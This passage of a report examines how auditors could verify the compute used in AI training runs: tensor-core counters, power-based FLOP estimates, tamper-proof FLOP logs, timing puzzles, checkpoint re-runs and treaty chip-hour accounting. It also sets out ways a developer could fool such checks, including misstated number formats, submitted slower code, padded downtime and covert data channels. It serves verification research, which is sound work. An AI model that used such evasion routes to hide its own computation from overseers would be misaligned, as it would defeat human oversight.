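To validate the measure, Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications whose operation counts they could calculate exactly. They tested 500 random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, running each for five minutes. The raw readings were typically one or two percentage points too high because they include the padding of incomplete tiles. After correction for this padding, at least 95% of the tests in every combination came within two points of the true rate. For 16-bit work on an H100, the correction cut the average error from 1.9 points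 to 0.06. The correction requires a profiler to count the operations the chip executes for each matrix size, so an auditor who didn't know the sizes would have to accept the larger error.

Sampling adds little error. Each reading gives the clock speed at a single instant, and the speed can change several times a second, but readings taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gave an average within about 0.2 points of the average from readings taken every second.

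### A fleet at 20%

NVIDIA saw the need for such a measure when engineers reviewed a group of its large internal clusters. Training MFU had averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy. An auditor who assumed the healthy range would have concluded that 43% to 60% of the training capacity had been used for something else.

Even the 20% figure covers only part of the fleet, because each team has to build the MFU calculation into its own training software and only about a fifth of the workloads had it. The company that designed the chips had no MFU figure for the other 80% of GPU-hours. Regulators who expect every developer to track utilization closely may therefore be too optimistic, at least about smaller and experimental jobs.

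Pedersen and colleagues then compared the counters with software-reported MFU for 608 training jobs, which NVIDIA researchers ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%. Individual jobs differed by 6.2 points on average, and the correlation was only 0.53. (The largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs, had an average MFU of 13.6%, so Beam's steady 21% was not unusually low.)

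Many of the worst mismatches came from errors in the software's FLOP count. Excluding 82 jobs with known miscounts raised the correlation to 0.78, but about one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than 10 points. The table includes a third kind of error, which the counters revealed in a separate job.

| Job | MFU from software | Counter | What the software got wrong | MFU after correction |
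|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 288 GPUs | 54% | 26% | Assumed each expert worked on 2,048 numbers per token instead of 512 | 18% |
| 8-billion-parameter hybrid model | 25% | 16% | Counted every layer as attention plus a dense layer | 18% in later runs, with the counter at 19% |
| 8-billion-parameter video model, 256 GPUs | 26% | 34% | Left out recomputation | 33% |

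The first error shows that the recipe side of an audit can also be badly wrong when a model has an unusual design. The software counted almost three times the job's real useful FLOP. If an auditor accepted that count, a developer could divert nearly two thirds of the declared capacity and the account would still balance.

After the correction, the counter read 39% higher than MFU for that job. Full recomputation and a few percent of padding would produce a gap of about that size, but Pedersen and colleagues don't identify the cause. The video model's corrected 33% is really HFU, which is closer to what the counter measures because the counter registers all matrix arithmetic.

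### How much slack a counter removes

The counter includes everything the tensor cores do, which helps an audit because a hidden job uses them too. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could supply 8.64e25 FLOP and the declared recipe needs 2.6e25. Without a measurement, as much as half the capacity could have been free. If the auditor has trustworthy counters for every chip over the whole period, all the work used 16-bit numbers, and the average reading is 31%, then the chips executed 2.7e25 FLOP in total. The recipe explains all but about 3% of this and padding could explain the rest, so the capacity that seemed to be free was idle.

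A reading of 40% would be harder to interpret. It would mean the chips executed 3.5e25 FLOP, a third more than the recipe requires. The extra 8.6e24 FLOP could come from a second job or from full recomputation, which adds exactly a third. The counter can't distinguish the two, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as a rerun of a few declared steps.

Measurement error matters more as runs get larger. Among the production jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the average gap between the counter and software figures was 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on job size, or 2% to 12% of the MFU. In the example, 12% of the recipe is 3.1e24 FLOP, nearly as much as Reflection used to pre-train Beam.

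Pedersen and colleagues found closer agreement on one large run, which used 6,144 GB200s for about 30 days. The counter and the software agreed to within one point on average, and the correlation across 174 jobs in the run was 0.977. The run mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the team calculated MFU against a peak that blended the three.

It also showed why an auditor has to know the number format. The counter records active cycles, and a GB200 does four times as many 4-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones. A reading of 30% could therefore mean 7.5e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit or 3e15 in 4-bit. When the team switched to 16-bit alone for debugging, the chips did about as many operations per second as before, but the counter reading rose. A developer that misstated the format could hide a large amount of arithmetic even if the counter reading was accurate.

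### Estimating FLOP from power

An experiment in September 2026 tested whether an auditor could estimate the arithmetic in a training run without seeing the code. The researcher used two NVIDIA V100s, a chip from 2017, and recorded three signals: the power each chip drew, the share of time its memory interface was active, and the data that passed between the two chips. The first version of the estimator used a linear formula:

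FLOP ≈ (E − m×M − n×N − p×t) ÷ e

E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, N is the data moved between the chips, and t is the duration. The constants are the energy needed to move each unit of data to or from memory (m) and between chips (n), a fixed overhead in watts (p), and the energy per arithmetic operation (e). The formula subtracts the energy used for data movement and overhead from E, then divides the remainder by e to get the number of operations.

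The researcher trained small language models in 88 configurations, ten times each, varying width, depth, text length and batch size. The researcher used two thirds of the configurations to fit the constants and the rest to test the result, repeating this with 200 random splits. PyTorch supplied the true operation counts.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between chips | 15.1% |
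| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, power alone beat the linear formula with all three signals. This may be because memory activity and traffic rose and fell with power in these workloads, so fitting extra constants to them mostly added noise. If so, the result might not hold for jobs with a different balance of arithmetic and communication.

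The 10% error is a median, so although it is within the European Commission's 30% margin, half of the errors were larger. With the three-signal formula, many configurations were off by more than 20%. On a run of 1e26 FLOP, a 10% error is 1e25 FLOP, which equals the EU threshold. A longer measurement wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because if the fitted energy per operation is wrong for a particular model, the error grows in proportion to the run.

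The test conditions also favored the estimator. The workloads processed random tokens on two old chips, so there were no slow machines, network congestion or crashes. All used 16-bit numbers. The researcher dropped three configurations in which the chips were busy less than 80% of the time. This reasonably reflects what developers aim for, but audits are hardest when chips spend much of their time waiting. Deliberately altered workloads raised the median error to about 25%.

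### Why energy tracks arithmetic loosely

Estimating FLOP from energy depends on knowing the energy per operation, which isn't a fixed property of a chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an A100 by running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. Changing one factor at a time gave these typical ratios between the most and least expensive cases:

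| What changed | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit | 13.5 |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 |
| Whether data stayed in the chip's cache or streamed through it | 1.04 |

Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation because longer numbers need more circuitry. An auditor who knows the format can account for this effect, but energy per operation still varies by a factor of two. With 16-bit numbers, each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, so a kilowatt-hour could have powered between 1.6e18 and 3.3e18 FLOP.

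The values matter because a circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and some data cause more switching. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites an earlier test in which an A100 drew 67% more power and ran 4% slower when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied matrices of fixed values. Real training data should vary less than this. Kimpson and colleagues' range runs from matrices of zeros to values chosen to cause as much switching as possible, and no useful model trains on either.

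Software also adds variation because it can compute the same mathematical result in different ways. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two methods of multiplying 32-bit matrices on a GB200. Combining several 16-bit multiplications drew more power than using the chip's 32-bit units directly, but took less than half the time and was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices.

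The effect of data location is tiny even though the survey *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that moving data uses more energy than arithmetic in current chips. This is because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it, which spreads the energy of the fetch over many operations. Kimpson and colleagues expect location to matter much more in work limited by memory speed.

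Generating text for reinforcement learning is that kind of work, and idle power raises its energy per operation further. Kimpson and colleagues' A100 drew 63 watts before any program had loaded and up to 96 watts just after a heavy job. The A100s that Ai2 used for generation reached at most about 1% of peak, or 3.1e12 FLOP/s. At that rate, 63 watts comes to 20 trillionths of a joule per operation before counting any arithmetic or memory traffic, which is 9 to 18 times the energy used by the 16-bit matrix multiplications. An auditor who applied an energy rate from pre-training to a reinforcement learning run would greatly overestimate how much arithmetic the chips did.

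The built-in power sensors can also miss changes in power draw. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that NVIDIA's standard tool sampled power during only 25% of the running time on A100s and H100s. NVIDIA has offered instantaneous readings since a software update in May 2023, but according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), the value still updates only about ten times a second. These gaps matter more for measuring short operations than for averaging over a month of training, as long as the work doesn't repeat in step with the sensor.

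Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation. The readings should be better for testing claims about downtime. A working A100 can draw 400 watts, several times its idle level, so if a developer attributed two days of lost time to crashes when the chips were training something else, the power record would contradict that claim. The record would be less useful for checking a claim that a job hung, because chips can draw power while they wait for one another.

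### A FLOP log that the operator can't edit

All of these methods depend on readings that no one has falsified. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that someone with control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman and Tajdari's software used nine routine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, to separate training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models. But they say that when a developer owns its chips, the method works only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

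*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding that protection to the chips. A small, openly published processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, observe what the chip does and sign statements about it. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than a given amount of FLOP without revealing the exact total or the model's design.

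*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches how the count could work across a cluster. Each chip starts with an empty memory, a new identity and a FLOP count of zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of its own count and the latest counts it has received from others. The recipient adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the rest. Every result therefore comes with a record of all the arithmetic that could have contributed to it.

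The log keeps a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

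A developer might try to split one large run into several small ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as new "data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that data from outside the cluster should require either an auditor's explanation or a long delay before use. With a cap of 1e26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 1e27 FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

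The log would rely on an accurate count from each chip instead of an assumed utilization rate. Petrie and Aarne assume such a count is available and suggest that it could come from performance counters, code inspection or power use. Any error in those methods would carry over into the log. They also note that the log could miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training data. The Commission's guidelines count that work, and in reinforcement learning it can be substantial.

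So far this is mostly a design. The 2025 reports mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems are unsolved and that early versions might have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the processor into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier development. Replacing an existing part, such as the card that connects each chip to the network, could be faster. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that monitoring software with verifiable readings did not yet exist.

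### Testing a chip from outside

Monfared and colleagues tried to learn about a chip's activity without trusting anything it reports. An outside computer sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. If the chip is also doing other work, the answer should take longer.

They tested four kinds of puzzle on NVIDIA's H100 and its smaller T4. In one, an H100 multiplies two random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies the same tensor cores as AI training. The multiplication takes 7e13 FLOP, but the outside computer can check the result with less than a thousandth as many by multiplying the matrices by a few random lists of numbers. Two other puzzles use the general-purpose units. In each case, the response slowed when the chip was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

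The fourth puzzle tests the chip's memory. The outside computer places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs the block. If the operator has moved the data to the host machine to make room for a model, the calculation takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In one test, loading a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory, which the delay revealed.

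Three of the four puzzles use extra power and slow the language models that Monfared and colleagues ran alongside them. The memory test takes little computing time but occupies three quarters of a typical H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which a developer training a large model couldn't spare. Monfared and colleagues also don't set thresholds for a suspicious delay or report how often the tests would give a false alarm or miss hidden work.

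The memory test looks more useful for chips that are supposed to be idle. Reflection, for example, kept 768 spare chips outside Beam's main job. If a developer said such spares were idle, the test could check this without taking capacity from the main job. The test would not show how much arithmetic the other chips had done.

An auditor can also attach its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a change in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters, probably because memory speed limits that step. The operator's software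 can't alter these readings, but the auditor would need physical access to the chips and a way to protect the probe.

The probe identifies the type of work but not the number of operations. It could help expose training on chips that a developer declared for inference, but not a second training job run inside a declared training job.

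## Accounting for chip-hours in proposed international agreements

Researchers have drafted agreements under which countries would limit large training runs and inspect each other's data centers. Inspectors might have to detect violations that a government wants to hide, without reading any code.

Under such an agreement, a data center operator could declare all its jobs, have inspectors verify them, and argue that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a banned run. This argument requires a utilization rate to convert the declared FLOP into chip-hours.

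### How few hours a violation needs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. These four would ban training outright above thresholds ranging from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also ban post-training above 1e23 FLOP and monitor any run above 1e22 FLOP.

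Suppose that a hidden run reaches 40% utilization on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s. Each chip-hour then yields 1.44e18 useful FLOP.

| Size of hidden run (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 6,900 | 42 minutes |
| 1e23 | 69,000 | 7 hours |
| 1e24 | 690,000 | 2.9 days |
| 1e25 | 6.9 million | 29 days |
| 1e27 | 690 million | 7.9 years |

Under a limit of 1e27 FLOP, a data center of this size could leave years of chip time unexplained without raising suspicion, but under a limit of 1e24 FLOP, it would have to account for all but three days of its chip time.

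Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this argument "non-trivial". In their example, a developer declares a run of 1e25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5e25, because the chips repeated operations to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would explain only 3.3e24 of the extra 5e24 FLOP, and the remaining 1.7e24 would exceed the strictest proposed limit.

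### Where the proposals need an efficiency figure

An early proposal, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), avoids the problem of uncertain utilization by inspecting chips instead of adding up their hours. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run produced each fingerprint.

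The number of chips to inspect depends on how many a banned run would occupy. Shavit assumes that the run uses every chip at its full peak speed, so it occupies as few chips as possible and is hardest to find. Under that assumption, a country with 100,000 H100s would need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1e25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and about 300 inspections would give the same chance. Overestimating utilization therefore leads to extra inspections but doesn't make a run more likely to be missed.

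The same assumption would be useless for adding up chip-hours. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips ran for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, on a recipe that takes 2.6e25 FLOP. At full peak speed, the recipe would need only 7.2 million chip-hours, so the other 70% of the chip-hours would look suspicious.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out the accounting in more detail. They note that utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips. One of them assumes that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently:

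Chip-hours accounted for = declared useful FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The auditor sets the MFU high so that a developer can't gain hidden hours by exceeding it. This protects against cheating but puts honest, less efficient developers at a disadvantage. If the auditor assumes 50% in the example, the recipe accounts for 14.4 million chip-hours, and an honest developer that achieved 30% can't explain the other 9.6 million. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best rate achievable in practice rather than a large overestimate, and helping slower developers reach it, though that could mean giving technical help to a rival country.

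An auditor can instead estimate how much arithmetic the chips performed, for example from their power draw, and compare it with the declared useful FLOP multiplied by an allowed ratio of HFU to MFU. Idle time no longer affects the comparison, but recomputation does. If the allowed ratio is 1, a developer that recomputed the whole forward pass can't account for a quarter of its arithmetic. If the ratio is 4/3, a developer that recomputed nothing can hide a job a third as large as the declared one. Estimating arithmetic from power draw also adds error, with a median of about 10% even in the best case of the V100 experiment.

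Efficiency also depends on which chips do which job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could claim to have given each server its slower job while giving each its faster one, leaving half of its computation undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to show that they assigned jobs to chips efficiently.

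The remaining method checks whether each chip's power draw or network traffic looks like the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested this by recording the current a GPU drew. A model fitted only to idle time and permitted inference flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour. The test also doesn't cover a facility whose declared work includes training. There, a developer might compress the declared job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern, a risk Baker and colleagues raise.

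All three methods require an accurate list of jobs. A developer could claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicate jobs and checking the code for unused operations, which they consider harder to catch.

Some proposals assume a utilization rate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which cloud companies calculate each customer's compute from peak speed, utilization, active time and number of chips. If a company can't measure utilization, it may use a default. With a default of 30%, a customer that achieved 50% would appear to have used only 60% of the compute it actually used.

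### Timing a sample of the declared run

An auditor can replace the assumed rate with a measurement by re-running part of the job. Shavit builds on a method called proof of learning, in which the developer saves the ordered training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighboring checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the training that should produce the later one, using the same data. The result must closely match the later checkpoint but need not be identical, because hardware noise makes repeated runs diverge.

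The re-run would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The re-run's original purpose is to check what the developer trained, but if the cluster has the same type of chips and a similar network, the auditor can also time the steps and calculate the MFU. This requires the code to run at its original speed. Baker and colleagues note that developers may need to submit two versions, one arranged for easy checking and one for measuring compute.

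The time needed to re-run parts of a training run depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. Suppose the example run used batches of 16 million tokens, which makes 900,000 steps, and each step took about 23 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 256 chips could re-run 300 single steps in a little over a day. But if the developer saved a checkpoint only every 250 steps, re-running one segment from one checkpoint to the next would take 22 hours, and 300 segments would take about nine months.

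A small cluster also can't reproduce delays that arise only when thousands of chips wait for one another. Llama 3.1 405B's MFU fell when Meta doubled the number of chips, so a re-run on 256 chips would probably be somewhat faster per chip than the real job. A re-run doesn't show how often the job crashed or how long the chips sat idle between steps, so those claims still depend on logs.

The developer may also submit slower code than it used. For example, recomputing the forward pass slows training but needn't change the trained model, because it produces the same numbers. A developer could train without recomputation, submit a version with it, and pass the comparison of checkpoints. At the speeds that Korthikanti and colleagues measured, this would free about 22% of the declared hours. The auditor could test for this by switching recomputation off and checking whether the job still fits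 in memory. More generally, the auditor has to estimate how fast the declared job could have run, because timing the submitted code only shows how fast that version runs.

### One facility at three levels of information

Suppose a treaty permits two declared jobs at a data center with 10,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 1e15 FLOP/s. The data center spends 100 days pre-training the dense 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, then 50 days on reinforcement learning. The declared recipes require 2.6e25 and 1.3e24 useful FLOP, so the implied utilization is 30% for pre-training and 3% for reinforcement learning. The data center has to account for 36 million chip-hours in total.

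In this example, the auditor has confirmed the chip count, the number format and both recipes, and all the utilization figures count attention in the same way. The data center ran no experiments. Experiments would widen the range because developers often tune them less. Any hidden job would run at 40% utilization.

If the auditor has only published ranges, they have to allow for the highest reported utilization rate. For pre-training that is 60%, the top of Erben and colleagues' range. For reinforcement learning it is about 30%, the average across training and generating chips in Kang and colleagues' asynchronous test.

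Figures for the same chips and type of model lower these limits. Meta's best MFU for Llama 3.1 405B was 43%, and multiplying it by the 97% effective training time that ByteDance reported gives a limit of 42%. Published reinforcement learning runs differ too much in model, tasks and hardware to provide a similar limit, so this example uses a hypothetical limit of 6%, the best result in an auditor's confidential records of comparable runs.

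At the most detailed level, the auditor has step logs and checks them by re-running samples. Assume the following results:

| | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chip-hours | 24.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Time the re-run implies for the declared work | 20.6 million | 7.0 million |
| Restarts or waiting that the records support | 2.4 million | 3.0 million |
| Unexplained time | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
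| Possible error in the re-run's timing | 0.6 million (3%) | 0.7 million (10%) |

The auditor adds the unexplained time and the possible timing error to get the free capacity. The three levels compare as follows:

| What the auditor has | Free in pre-training | Free in reinforcement learning | Total free | Largest hidden run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ranges | 12.0 million | 10.8 million | 22.8 million (63%) | 3.3e25 |
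| Figures for similar runs | 6.8 million | 6.0 million | 12.8 million (36%) | 1.8e25 |
| Step logs and re-runs | 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 4.3 million (12%) | 6e24 |

These figures show how much hidden compute the auditor can't rule out, and they would be the same for an honest developer. Only the step logs and re-runs bring the possible hidden run below 1e25 FLOP, and it could still be six times the strictest proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP. A limit of 1e27 FLOP would need no accounting at this one site, because all its chips running at peak for 150 days could perform only 1.3e26 FLOP.

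Reinforcement learning accounts for a third of the chip-hours but nearly two thirds of the free time at the most detailed level. This result depends on the assumed 2.0 million unexplained hours, which could be much lower if the developer recorded when and why each chip was waiting.

### Losses that average out and errors that don't

Crashes add much less uncertainty to utilization over a long training run than over a single day. At Llama 3.1 405B's failure rate, 10,000 chips would have about 4.7 unexpected interruptions a day. Suppose the job loses an average of 20 minutes to each, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes because a few outages last for hours. The job then loses 6.6% of its time on average. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of that loss is 6.8 percentage points over one day, but only 0.7 points over 100 days.

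A wrong estimate of the efficiency level doesn't shrink in this way. If the job ran at 33% utilization but the auditor accepts 30%, 9.1% of the capacity is free every day.

| | After one day | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random variation in restart losses | 16,000 chip-hours | 160,000 chip-hours |
| Hours freed by accepting 30% instead of 33% | 22,000 chip-hours | 2.2 million chip-hours |

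The two are similar in size on the first day. By the end, the error in the efficiency level is more than 13 times as large as the other and could hide a run of 3e24 FLOP.

Losses average out only if they are independent and the developer reports them truthfully. A software bug that slows every restart affects the whole run. If a developer adds 20 minutes to every reported restart, the false downtime grows with the length of the run, reaching 6.6% of the total. An auditor should also avoid taking all the timings at the same hour, because regular variation can bias the sample. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

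The auditor must also decide how to combine the uncertainties. The total of 4.3 million free hours adds the worst case for all four items in the audit: 1.0 and 2.0 million unexplained hours, and timing errors of 0.6 and 0.7 million. For independent errors, statisticians would instead take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 2.4 million. That would reduce the largest possible hidden run from 6e24 to 3.5e24 FLOP.

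This reduction isn't justified here, because the unexplained hours aren't random errors. A developer that wanted to cheat would use as many of them as it could in both jobs. Only the two timing errors might be independent. Combining them on that assumption gives 0.9 million hours instead of 1.3 million, and lowers the total only to 3.9 million. Even that reduction may be too large, because if the trusted cluster has a better network than the data center, both re-runs will be too fast and their errors should be added.

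Combining errors in quadrature, instead of adding them, helps more when an auditor checks many sites with independent measurements. For 100 similar sites, timing errors of 0.9 million chip-hours each would combine to 9 million, compared with 90 million if the auditor added them. But if the auditor assumed the same wrong efficiency at every site, that error would still grow a hundredfold.

### Evidence for every workload

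In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) argues that chip-hour totals, however precise, can't be enough to verify treaties that also restrict which models countries may deploy and what they may use them for. A country could break such rules with an approved model and an ordinary amount of compute, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each workload individually.

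In the proposed system, devices on the network cables record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all data entering and leaving a group of chips, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose random samples, and the operator must produce data that match the hashes and show that the declared computation gives the same output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for the recording devices that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips.

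The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If inspectors check 300 random records and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 0.1%. If records corresponded evenly to chip time, 0.1% of the example's 36 million chip-hours would yield 5e22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the uncertainty that remained after the step logs and re-runs.

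However, a hidden job might leave no record to sample. Cankaya proposes that all outgoing data be explainable by the recorded activity, and that shielding limit secret channels to less than a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, secretly sending out a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 50 years. The same channel could still carry 125 characters of text a second, so people outside could receive answers from a hidden model inside the building.

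The system also includes accounting for memory and computing time as a supporting check, so the efficiency problem still partly affects it. Re-running computations could help, because rounding errors in the results can reveal the batch size, the software and how the developer divided the model among chips. That would expose some false claims about a slow setup, though not a false claim of recomputation. Training is also harder to monitor than inference, because inspectors would have to treat the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its very fast internal links. The paper is a working draft, and several of its components still need to be built or tested.

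Cankaya's objection to totals is weaker for a treaty that limits only the size of training runs, since that rule restricts a total. In the example, detailed accounting without evidence for every workload could enforce a limit of 1e25 FLOP at one site, but not a limit of 1e24 FLOP.

### Limits on bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for large training runs, however efficiently they run. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose dividing chips into pods of 128. Chips within a pod could exchange data quickly, but each pod's outside connection would be just fast enough for the text that users send and receive. Training across many pods requires sharing gradients, which are far larger than that text. Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment, cameras and site visits, without seeing any code.

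The auditor does not need to know the utilization rate, because they can assume the pod runs at peak speed. With the example's chips, a pod could perform at most 1.1e22 FLOP a day. It would need at least 90 days to reach 1e24 FLOP and two and a half years to reach 1e25. A limit of 1e22 would be too low for this method, since one pod could exceed it in a day.

The protection depends on how much data a training run has to exchange. For a model the size of Beam, one full set of 16-bit gradients is about 1 terabyte, which would take 12 days to send at 1 megabyte per second. Compressing the gradients a hundredfold would cut that to less than three hours, which might be tolerable if the pods trained separately for long periods between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that advances in distributed training could defeat the limits. Harack, Trager and colleagues go further in *Verification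 for International AI Governance*. They assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so their proposals cover small data centers too.

Bandwidth limits also hinder some permitted work, such as processing images and video. They could still suit the chips that generate outputs in reinforcement learning, because those outputs are mainly text. These chips need frequent copies of the updated model, so the inspectors would have to allow large transfers into a pod and restrict only what leaves it. If 8,000 of the example's chips worked this way for the 50 days of reinforcement learning, no pod could exceed 5.5e23 FLOP, even at peak speed.

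Pre-training can't run under such limits because its chips have to exchange gradients at every step. The 1.6 million free hours in the example's pre-training would therefore remain, enough for a hidden run of 2.3e24 FLOP.
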